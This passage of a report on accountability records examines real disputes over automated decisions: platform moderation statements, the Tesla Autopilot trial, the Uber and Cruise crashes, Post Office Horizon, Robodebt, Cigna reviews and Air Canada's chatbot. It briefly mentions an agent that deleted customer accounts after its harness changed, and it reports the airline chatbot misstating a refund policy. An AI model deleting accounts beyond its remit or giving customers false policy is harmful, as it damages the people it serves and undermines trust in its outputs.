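| What must stay true for it to hold? | Not at all | 1 |
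| Can anyone re-derive it? | Not at all | 0 |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | Not at all | 0 |

The fifth row surprised Brandes most. He had expected most statements to explain why the item broke the rule, since the format has a field for that, but 18 of the 25 did not. Most of these only repeated the rule or category, or described the platform's procedure. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts.

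Under a stricter standard, which counts only a statement of fact about the item itself as an explanation, the number without an explanation rises to 24. The exception concerned a browser extension that asked for two named permissions it did not use, so its developer would know what to fix or dispute.

The "full" grade for who decided is also generous by the standard of the five case questions, because it requires only the platform's name and whether the decision was automated. A user who suspects a faulty model would not learn which model was involved.

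Brandes drew the platforms in random order, but the sample is too small to estimate how often platforms give empty reasons, and 23 of the statements date from a single day. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, without an independent human coder. He reports results under both standards because he adopted the stricter one only after reading 13 statements. The law requires the route of challenge in the statement sent to the user, and Brandes studied only the public versions, which explains why it was missing. The study still shows that a record can concern one decision, have the right fields and contain almost nothing about the case.

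### What general documents do well

System-level documentation is most clearly useful for comparing systems. A buyer choosing between two models needs results on the same tests, and a log from someone else's dispute would be of little use. Liang and colleagues found some evidence that people rely on model cards when choosing. They wrote detailed cards, spending about 40 minutes on each, for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none, and compared downloads in the three weeks before and after. Downloads rose moderately relative to those of 92 similar models without new cards.

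Public comparison can also prompt companies to disclose more. In an earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the US government they would protect their models against theft, 11 had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed how they protected their models, and Wan and colleagues attribute some of these disclosures to the index.

Before a release, general documents are almost the only evidence available to outsiders, because no customer has used the system yet. A regulator or buyer who wants to prevent harm has to rely on the test results, known risks and safeguards they describe. Gaps in the documents therefore matter at this stage, and only four of the 13 companies in the index both tested their models for risks before release and published the results with the model.

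After an incident, the same documents help investigators decide which records to request and which explanations to test. NTIA cites a comment by the consultancy Accenture that tracing the developers' decisions and reviewing the data can help find the source of a bias. The log of one refusal would hardly reveal that source. Developers have to keep the documents for as long as disputes last. NTIA agrees with commenters that this should be some years after a system goes out of use. One commenter suggested three years and another at least seven. If the opticians' supplier had kept a dated list of changes to its harness, an engineer could look up when the harness began to shorten search results and check which other accounts the agent had deleted since then.

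## Case reports: automated vehicles and their crash records

Crashes involving automated vehicles are a good test of what can be established from each kind of record. The vehicles store what their sensors detect and how the software responds, and courts and accident investigators publish much of what they find.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed while the driver remains responsible. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a T-junction at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

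Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. Tesla blamed McGee alone. Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped in those circumstances.

The owner's manual partly supported Tesla. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), it restricted the steering feature to "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". McGee was on a two-lane rural road and looking at the floor. But Tesla's software let drivers turn on Autopilot on such roads, which was one of the defects the plaintiffs alleged. The manual also could not show what the car had detected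 that evening.

After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packs its data into a file called a snapshot and uploads it to the company. Tesla can use the file to make an annotated video of what the car detected, planned and commanded. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla received the snapshot from the fatal crash within moments of the collision. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do.

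The plaintiffs began asking for the data in May 2023, during discovery, when each side must disclose evidence. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla produced front-camera video and some diagnostic logs but maintained that it had never received the full snapshot. Tesla said its staff had searched for the two identifiers that normally lead to a snapshot, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had not sent the file. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla told the court that it had no further log data.

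That August the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which still had them five years after the crash. They hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. He worked from a forensic copy and within minutes found the snapshot data and confirmation that Tesla had received the upload. Tesla later admitted that the file had been on its servers all along.

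The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the evidence and trying to destroy it, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against the company without a trial. She refused because she found too little evidence that Tesla had acted deliberately. She called its failure to find the file negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and analysing the data. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, described the company as "clumsy". However, according to Thadani and Siddiqui, an Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken action to delete the server copy.

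In the annotated video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and plans a path straight through the parked Tahoe. At 62 mph, it would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Smith told the jury that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer used the same video to argue that the car had failed to warn him. Both could be right, because the snapshot established what the car detected, while the parties disagreed about what a car should do after detecting a vehicle and a pedestrian.

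Other parts of the record were incomplete or hard to interpret. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, and the car did not report a cause. Even with the data, the parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic emergency braking.

According to entries from earlier drives, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which suspend Autopilot when a driver is inattentive, in the three months he owned the car. He often pulled over, put the car briefly into Park and resumed using Autopilot. These entries are evidence against both McGee and Tesla, which had recorded the misuse without significantly restricting his access to Autopilot.

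In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The law firm Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) reports compensation of $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo before that split. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million.

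Besides the snapshot, the jury heard about McGee's admissions, the warnings in the car, Elon Musk's public statements and other Autopilot crashes, and the verdict does not show how much weight each received. The dispute over the missing file may have hurt Tesla more than the file's contents, which Smith had called "amazingly helpful" to the defence. Tesla complained that three witnesses had testified only about this dispute, and that the plaintiffs had presented it as a sign of a guilty conscience. It argued that the handling of data after a crash has no bearing on whether a car is defective. Judge Bloom had ruled that the issue could not justify punitive damages, but Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, told the press that she thought the jury had awarded them for that reason.

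In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups asked the court to reverse both the finding of liability and the punitive damages (*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026). The attorneys general of those three states also filed a brief supporting Tesla (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page (2026) lists the appeal as pending and has no update after July.

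### The Uber crash in Tempe

Investigators had much less trouble getting the data in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road on 18 March 2018. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal fault, tried to find out why neither the car nor the operator had avoided her.

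Uber's procedures required the operator to watch the road and keep her hands just above the steering wheel. Federal policy on automated vehicles had gone through three versions, but the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) notes that the policy offered no means of evaluating a driving system. To reconstruct the crash, investigators needed the car's data, which Uber supplied for the whole trip. The data showed them how the system had classified the pedestrian and where it expected her to go.

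| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
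| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Investigators could not see why the changing labels mattered without knowing how Uber had designed the software. Each time the system reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it repeatedly treated the woman walking across the road as a new object with no history of movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

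The lost time could have been enough to save her. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from her, travelling at 44.6 mph. Uber limited how hard the system could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation with those limits gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres, so the car could have stopped if the system had predicted her path correctly at that moment. When the system detected the danger at 1.2 seconds, the car had little more than 20 metres left. The system then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. The operator heard an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

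The log and the design information together show which step introduced the error (the fourth case question). The NTSB, however, named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The record of the car's classifications could not have established either finding. Video from inside the car showed the operator looking down towards her phone for an extended period and looking up only about a second before the collision. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

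Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassification. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). Anyone who tested only the new version might therefore have concluded that the car could handle this situation. US law bars the use of NTSB reports in claims for damages, so a claimant would have had to bring the underlying data to court separately.

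### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Regulators' main complaint was that Cruise's account of the crash left out the dragging, which its own data showed.

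Cruise had designed its cars to move out of traffic after certain collisions, so a general description of the system would have made this manoeuvre sound sensible. Engineering consultants who examined the taxi's data found that it had misclassified the collision as a side impact. If it had classified the collision correctly, it should have stayed where it was.

In a January 2024 report, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, compared the record with what the company had told regulators. Cruise had video of the dragging by the morning after the crash. At meetings that day, its staff played the video, or tried to, but did not mention the dragging. Poor internet connections may have prevented some officials from seeing it. Cruise's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, also omitted the dragging. California's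 Department of Motor Vehicles maintained that Cruise had not shown it that part of the video, and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

The video showed clearly that the taxi had dragged her, and regulators could check Cruise's report against it. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The vehicle's data could not show what officials had seen on their screens at the meetings, so that part of the dispute depended on people's recollections.

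### What vehicle recorders must store

Tesla, Uber and Cruise all kept far more data than the rules for vehicle recorders require. An event data recorder, often called a car's black box, stores a few seconds of data around a crash. The US regulation, Part 563, does not require carmakers to install one, but it specifies what an installed recorder must store. This includes speed, accelerator position and brake use in the five seconds before the crash, the change in speed during it, and information about the driver's seat belt and the airbags. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule that extends the five-second period to 20 seconds for future vehicles.

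UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which can drive a car on motorways without constant supervision. It requires a separate recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure. Each entry has a date and time, and it must be possible to identify the software version that was running.

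| Case question | US event data recorder | UN R157 recorder |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | The car's speed and braking, whoever controlled them | Main events, such as takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres |
| What information did it have? | No | No |
| Which version, instructions and settings were in force? | No | The software version, and whether the system was on |
| Which step introduced the error? | No | Severe failures, but not a misclassified object |
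| Who authorised or reviewed the action? | No | Whether the driver or the system was in control |

In Tempe, an event data recorder would have shown that the car slowed slightly and that the operator did not brake before impact. A recorder built to the UN rule would also have shown that the system was active until the operator took the wheel. She did so 0.02 seconds before impact, but the UN format records time only to the second, so a reader could not have told whether she acted just before the collision or most of a second earlier. Neither device would have stored the changing classifications.

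The UN rule would not have helped in Key Largo, because the United States does not apply it and it does not cover driver assistance such as Autopilot. There was evidence of what the car had detected because Tesla had chosen to collect it.

### Which disputes become known

These cases are an unusual selection, so they do not show that the record usually turns up in the end. Tesla rarely faces a jury over a crash, because judges often dismiss such suits or the parties settle (Fortune, 2025). Thadani and Siddiqui count two earlier cases that Tesla won and at least four that it settled before trial. The Benavides case could easily have ended the same way. The plaintiffs say that they turned down a confidential offer, and before they recovered the car's computers, they were preparing for trial without the snapshot.

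A dispute may never become public because nobody has a record of the crash or because the record is too clear. A claimant with no data may be unable to find a lawyer, or may accept a small settlement. If the log clearly shows that the driver was at fault, the claimant may give up. If it shows a defect, the company has good reason to settle quickly and confidentially. Trials are therefore more likely to involve records that both sides can interpret in their own favour, as in Miami. Investigators also concentrate on deaths and serious injuries, which adds a further bias.

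For these reasons, we cannot use case reports to estimate how often a record decides a dispute, or how often a valid claim fails for lack of one. They are better evidence of what can go wrong, because one well-documented case can show that a company may overlook a crucial file on its own servers. The plaintiffs in Miami discovered this only because the police had kept the car's computers and a hacker could read them. The hacker now says that Tesla has tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract it after a similar accident today. If he is right, a future claimant might have to rely on Tesla to search for the data itself.

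## Case reports: accounting software, scores and benefit decisions

The plaintiffs in Miami found a second copy of the crash data in the car. People who ran post offices in Britain were in a worse position, because the fullest record of what happened at their counters was in an archive run by Fujitsu, which extracted data when the Post Office asked. Horizon, the accounting system Fujitsu supplied, is not AI, but the disputes about it are an unusually well-documented example of an organisation using general claims about a system to defend its decisions about individuals.

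### Horizon and the claim that it was robust

The Post Office introduced Horizon in its branches in 2000. Subpostmasters, who run branches under contract, had to balance their accounts every four or five weeks by comparing their cash and stock with the amounts Horizon calculated. If the branch held less than Horizon's figures, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible for the shortfall. According to *Lee Castleton v Post Office Ltd & Anor* (Trower, 2026), the Post Office pursued many subpostmasters for money and obtained convictions against hundreds of people, which courts have since held to be wrongful.

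In a group action that ran from 2016 to 2019, 555 current and former subpostmasters argued that the Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, had produced false shortfalls. The Post Office replied that Horizon was "robust" and extremely unlikely to be the cause. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) describes how the Post Office's expert, Worden, started from Horizon's architecture and safeguards and used a statistical calculation to conclude that bugs had not caused the claimants' shortfalls. The Post Office's barrister suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be hit by lightning than to suffer a loss in the branch accounts through a bug. Fraser, the judge, found the assumptions behind the calculation invalid and gave it no weight.

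Even a sound calculation would have been little help in judging a disputed account. If a bug created a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 monthly accounts, a network of 10,000 branches would have about 12 false shortfalls a year. The affected subpostmasters would be among the most likely to complain, so false shortfalls would be much more common among disputed accounts than among all accounts.

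The Post Office answered individual testimony with general claims too. Latif, a subpostmaster whom it had trusted to train others, testified that he had moved £2,000 from one terminal to another and that the money had disappeared from Horizon. The Post Office's witness replied, in effect, that this could not have happened if Latif had followed the correct steps. Fraser accepted Latif's account and compared the Post Office's attitude with insisting that the earth is flat.

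The claimants' expert, Coyne, started from individual incidents. Fujitsu's support staff kept a record of each reported problem, called a PEAK, and a separate log of known errors. Coyne and his team considered about 7,500 of these documents, nearly ten times as many as Worden. In one incident from 2003, a subpostmaster booked £13,910 of cash into the wrong part of his accounts. When he tried to reverse the entry, the software added the amount instead of subtracting it, doubling the discrepancy to £27,820. He got the blame at first, but Fujitsu traced the problem to a wrong mathematical sign that an earlier fix had introduced.

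By the end of the trial, the Post Office could no longer deny that Horizon had contained many bugs. Fraser concluded that the first version, used until 2010, was not robust and that its successor's robustness was questionable. Both experts agreed that the version in use by 2019 was far better.

The subpostmasters did not have the error log when they were trying to explain their shortfalls. It was a general document, but a subpostmaster could have searched it for a fault that matched the shortfall. Fujitsu disclosed another 5,000 entries from the log in September 2019, months after the trial had ended.

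### The audit data

The most detailed evidence in a dispute about one branch was the audit data, which recorded everything done on Horizon, including staff keystrokes at the counter. From 1999, Fujitsu's contract required it to keep an audit trail that nobody could alter or delete. To see any of it, the Post Office sent Fujitsu an audit record query (ARQ), and "ARQ" also came to mean the extracted data.

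The Post Office did not routinely consult the full audit data before deciding how to handle a discrepancy. It relied on management data from other systems, including one called Credence. In October 2012, Credence appeared to show that the subpostmaster at Lepton in Yorkshire had reversed a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment. He paid the Post Office the money but denied reversing the payment, and he brought in a forensic accountant because he feared for his reputation. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, then checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster had not made the reversal.

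Credence had other weaknesses as evidence. Its time stamps differed from Fujitsu's by an hour, and in 2011 the auditors Ernst & Young found that some users could change its reports without a documented request or approval.

The Post Office argued that the audit store was separate and sealed, and that opening it hundreds of times a day would be disproportionate. Coyne agreed that using it for every routine correction would be too slow and expensive. Fraser agreed too, but thought this was irrelevant to a serious dispute. The store was sealed only in the sense that nobody should be able to change the data, and people could read it as often as they liked. Fraser called audit data "the best evidence available of what has occurred on Horizon" and said that the Post Office should consult it whenever it disagreed with a subpostmaster about who or what was to blame.

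Fujitsu charged the Post Office a fee, apparently hundreds of pounds, for each request beyond an annual allowance, which may have discouraged requests. Fraser thought the cost was no excuse when someone might lose a job or face prosecution. He also acknowledged that some subpostmasters would not immediately understand the data.

Fraser did not decide in the judgment whether a bug had caused any particular claimant's shortfall. He intended to examine individual accounts at later trials, but the parties settled on 10 December 2019, six days before he published his findings. The Post Office paid £52.25 million.

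General findings had more effect in the criminal courts. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it in Hamilton v Post Office. SCCRC's *Colin Smith v HMA* (2024), a Scottish appeal decision, recounts that the court held that the 39 defendants had not had a fair trial and that prosecuting them at all was an affront to the public conscience. In a later appeal, the court described a "material risk" that an apparent shortfall came from a bug rather than missing cash. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so that risk can undermine a conviction even if nobody can identify the bug.

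The court still had to assess how much each prosecution had depended on Horizon. It upheld three convictions because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to them. In May 2024, Parliament quashed hundreds of other convictions by statute without examining the individual accounts.

### Lee Castleton's spreadsheet

Lee Castleton became subpostmaster of the Marine Drive branch in Bridlington in July 2003. The Post Office suspended him the following year over shortfalls and later sued him. He had no lawyer at the six-day trial. In January 2007, Judge Havery concluded that Horizon had been working properly and that the shortfalls were real. Castleton had to pay more than £25,000, legal costs raised the total to £309,807, and he went bankrupt.

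In October and November 2005, the Post Office requested audit data for Castleton's branch covering January to March 2004. According to *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2023), Fujitsu's staff were supposed to retrieve files from the archive, rebuild the branch's store of messages, select certain fields with a query tool, export these to an Excel spreadsheet and post it to the Post Office on a CD. Fujitsu could not see what the Post Office passed on to Castleton.

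The ten standard fields covered the user, counter, stock unit, transaction, time, customer session, type of operation, product, quantity and value, though the Post Office could ask for others. *First Witness Statement of Gerald Barnes* (Barnes, 2023) explains further columns in two surviving pages of the spreadsheet, which cover 2 February 2004. One of these columns shows whether staff scanned a barcode or typed in the entry. The next table applies the five case questions to those columns.

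| Case question | Castleton's spreadsheet |
|---|---|
| What did the system do? | The transactions it recorded, but not how it calculated the expected cash |
| What information did it have? | Product, quantity, value and method of entry |
| Which version, instructions and settings were in force? | No |
| Which step introduced the error? | No |
| Who authorised or reviewed the action? | The user who was logged in |

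The spreadsheet could therefore have helped Castleton find a transaction he had not made, or one that was missing, but he could not have learned from it that the software had a known fault. Patterson, a Fujitsu director, conceded he could not confirm that ARQ data alone was enough for a subpostmaster to tell whether Horizon was working correctly.

The Post Office's first request asked Fujitsu to comment on any helpdesk calls that might indicate a fault, and Fujitsu supplied the call logs in November 2005. The *Claimant's Skeleton Argument* (2026) from Castleton's current lawsuit refers to evidence that Anne Chambers of Fujitsu gave in 2023. According to the argument, her manager told her while she was preparing for Castleton's trial that the error log was not to be disclosed. This is one party's account, and no court has yet ruled on it.

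Nobody can now check the surviving pages against the original data. Barnes, a software developer in Fujitsu's audit team, suggested running the extraction again with different software and comparing the results, but the data for that day no longer exist. Under a rule adopted in 2004, Fujitsu kept audit data for seven years. By the time it stopped deleting them in 2014, it had deleted everything in the archive from before about June 2007. Messages from Castleton's branch for 12 March to 2 April 2004 survive because somebody had copied them to a CD.

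In March 2025, Castleton sued the Post Office and Fujitsu for more than £2 million. He alleges that they conspired to withhold evidence of Horizon's unreliability and that the Post Office obtained the 2007 judgment by fraud. The Post Office has apologised to him and says it has repeatedly offered to have the judgment set aside by consent, but Castleton wants a court to find that there was fraud.

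The main obstacle to Lee Castleton's claims is the 2019 settlement, in which he and the other claimants gave up a wide range of claims. The Post Office argues that these include his present ones, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office and Fujitsu file their defence against Lee Castleton*. Fujitsu argues that if the settlement released the Post Office, it also released Fujitsu, because Castleton accuses both of committing the same wrong together. Castleton says the settlement does not cover these claims, that it would be unconscionable for the Post Office to rely on it, and that the Post Office obtained it by misrepresenting why Jenkins had not testified in 2019.

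In January 2026, the High Court ordered a separate trial about the settlement. For that trial, it would assume that Castleton's claims were viable and that the Post Office had known this when it settled. On 12 May, the Court of Appeal ruled that the plan was unworkable. Solicitors Journal's *Castleton v Post Office* explains that a judge could not decide whether the Post Office was acting unconscionably without examining who there had known what. The Court of Appeal asked for submissions on whether a separate trial still made sense without the assumption about what the Post Office knew. The fraud allegation remained untried, more than 19 years after the original judgment.

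### The missing transactions at Apex Corner

A later case shows that even a request for audit data may not produce the whole record. In August 2023, while the former subpostmaster of the Apex Corner branch in London was appealing to the Court of Appeal, the Post Office asked Fujitsu for data covering several months, including March and April 2008. Fujitsu supplied a spreadsheet for each month. The subpostmaster had a report of Giro cheques dated 10 April 2008 that listed 13 transactions missing from all the spreadsheets.

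Barnes explained the discrepancy to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024). In March 2008, a technical fault had stopped many transactions, including these 13, from being copied from the branch's counter to the central servers. Fujitsu's support staff discovered this in April and inserted the transactions remotely, using the number of a counter that did not exist at the branch. The audit system then sealed them in files dated April, although the transactions still had March dates.

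When Fujitsu's staff prepared the spreadsheets 15 years later, they searched each month's files for transactions from the same month.

| Date of transaction | Date of sealed file | Found in 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | March 2008 | Yes |
| March 2008 | April 2008 | No (the 13 missing transactions) |
| April 2008 | April 2008 | Yes |

The transactions were therefore in the archive but missing from the extract. Barnes found them by searching the April files for March transactions. Automatic checks then found gaps in the numbering of the reinserted messages. Barnes could not explain these gaps, which hardly ever occurred in normal data. Fujitsu decided to search three months of files in future, and Barnes's colleague began writing software to find out how common the problem was.

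Asked by counsel to the inquiry, Barnes said it was highly likely that the error would have stayed hidden without the subpostmaster's Giro report. *Post Office given ‘unreliable’ audit data in Court of Appeal case* (Payne, 2024) quotes Barnes's written statement that the spreadsheet "was unreliable". The appeal was still pending when he testified, so his evidence does not show what effect the missing transactions had on its outcome.

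Fraser had described audit data as complete and accurate. Apex Corner shows that a court also needs to know how somebody searched the archive, though it does not refute his view that audit data was better evidence than Credence. The problem could affect other cases. Patterson's statement, written before Fujitsu identified the fault at Apex Corner, listed several incidents that might have affected the archive or the extracts, including duplicated transactions and omissions by operators. Fujitsu had found about 2,400 ARQ requests dating from November 2002 onwards and said it could not investigate the reliability of the data supplied for each one.

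### Houston's teacher scores

Subpostmasters could at least recount their cash, but teachers in Houston, Texas, had no comparable way to check the scores that threatened their jobs. The school district used a statistical model to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could treat a low score as grounds for ending a contract. The teachers' union and several teachers sued, arguing that the district was depriving them of their jobs without due process.

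In Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District (2017), the teachers had general explanations of the scoring method. But SAS, the company that calculated the scores, treated its equations and source code as trade secrets and did not share them even with the district. The federal court noted that the district did not verify the scores itself. The teachers' expert testified, without contradiction, that nobody could check a score without the equations, the code and the data-handling rules.

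A full record of one teacher's results would not have been enough, because each score depended on the results of other teachers' pupils. The district told teachers that it could not correct one score without rerunning the analysis for everyone. That would be expensive and might change the scores of teachers who had not complained. For a relative score, the decision-level evidence therefore has to include the data on everyone in the comparison.

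Judge Stephen Smith allowed the teachers' claim about fair procedure to go to trial but ruled for the district on their other claims. He wrote that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. He did not find that any score was wrong. Typing errors or faults in the code could have affected the scores, but teachers could not show this without a way to check.

The judge did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. He reasoned that if a public body could not give teachers a fair procedure while relying on a secret algorithm, the right remedy was to overturn the policy. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores that they could not independently test. The lack of a checkable record thus hurt the district's position, whereas in the Horizon cases it harmed subpostmasters for years, partly because courts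 presumed that Horizon was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not.

### The Apple Card inquiry

An organisation's records of individual decisions can also clear it of wrongdoing. In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and his wife, reported similar differences. Many people concluded that the card's algorithm discriminated against women.

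Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, replied that it did not consider an applicant's sex. That did not rule out a disadvantage to women, because a model can use other information that correlates with sex. The reply also did not explain any individual woman's credit limit.

In *Report on Apple Card Investigation*, the New York State Department of Financial Services (2021) analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. It also examined the complaints, and the bank could identify the reasons for its decisions in those cases, such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Some spouses had assumed that they would get equal credit limits because they shared their finances, but spouses can have very different credit histories if one is the main holder of most of the couple's cards and the other is only an authorised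 user.

Individual files cannot rule out a pattern of discrimination, so the regulator needed other evidence as well as the files. It found no violation of fair lending law, though it criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. The bank had recorded the reasons for its decisions but had often failed to explain them to applicants. The files contain private financial information and are not public, so outsiders have to trust the regulator's reading of them.

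### Cigna's claim reviews

The dispute about the American health insurer Cigna concerns the fifth case question, whether anyone had reviewed the decision. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a ProPublica investigation, described a system that compared the tests and treatments in a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the claim did not match the list, a Cigna doctor signed the refusal.

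According to internal records that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals at a time. These figures suggest that doctors did not review the claims, even though a description of the process would include a doctor's review and a refusal letter with a doctor's name on it would imply one.

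Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was a simple way to match codes, used for common and relatively inexpensive procedures, and did not involve AI. It also said the review took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. Patients could still have to pay for the treatment themselves.

None of this contradicts the reported times, and Cigna mainly argues that the claims did not need a longer review. An average of 1.2 seconds makes it very hard to believe that doctors were opening patients' files in most of these cases. A doctor could still have read a few of them carefully, so a patient challenging one refusal would want the time stamps for that claim and its batch.

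Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to continue. The judge ruled on whether the patients had made a valid legal claim, not on whether the doctors had read the files. The records have therefore had more effect on public debate than on any judgment. They matter because they include the time spent on review, and an entry that only named the reviewer would have looked complete without it.

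### Robodebt

Robodebt shows that disputes about decisions do not always need individual records. From 2015, the Australian government used the scheme to claim back welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The tax office knew how much a person had earned over a longer period, often a year, but the law based benefits on earnings in each fortnight. The scheme divided the total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual income.

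Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and receives benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. The year's earnings total A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight when averaged over the year. The scheme would count that A$1,000 as unreported income in every fortnight on benefits and calculate a debt. Recipients who disagreed had to produce payslips or bank statements, sometimes from years earlier.

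A log of such a decision would show correct inputs and correct arithmetic. The error was in the rule, and anybody could see that error from a general description of the scheme. An average cannot show what a person with irregular work earned in a particular fortnight, so it could not prove that they owed anything.

In November 2019, the government conceded this in a case brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared that her debt had no valid basis. The reasoning applied to everyone whose debt rested on averages alone. In 2020, the government announced that it would refund about 470,000 debts. When Justice Murphy approved the class action settlement in Prygodicz v Commonwealth (2021), he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

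Officials still needed individual records for the refunds, to separate debts based on averages from those based on payslips or other evidence. Finding out whether a particular person had been overpaid would also have required individual records.

Holmes (2023), in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, used internal emails, briefings and legal advice to trace how the scheme came about and who had authorised it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. That warning would not have appeared in the record of any individual debt. It belongs to the commissioning stage, which Cobbe and colleagues include in a reviewable process.

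## Case reports: chatbots and AI agents

A description of the Robodebt scheme was enough to reveal its error. Disputes about chatbots, however, usually begin with the conversation, because no published rule determines what a chatbot will tell a particular customer. In one small Canadian case, a screenshot of a single answer was enough evidence.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a partial refund. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

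Air Canada's web page "Bereavement travel" gave the correct policy, and the chatbot's answer linked to it. But the page did not record what the chatbot had told Moffatt. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the answer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) recounts that Moffatt emailed the screenshot to the airline in February 2023, and that a representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words". After that, the two sides disagreed only about who should bear the cost.

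Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

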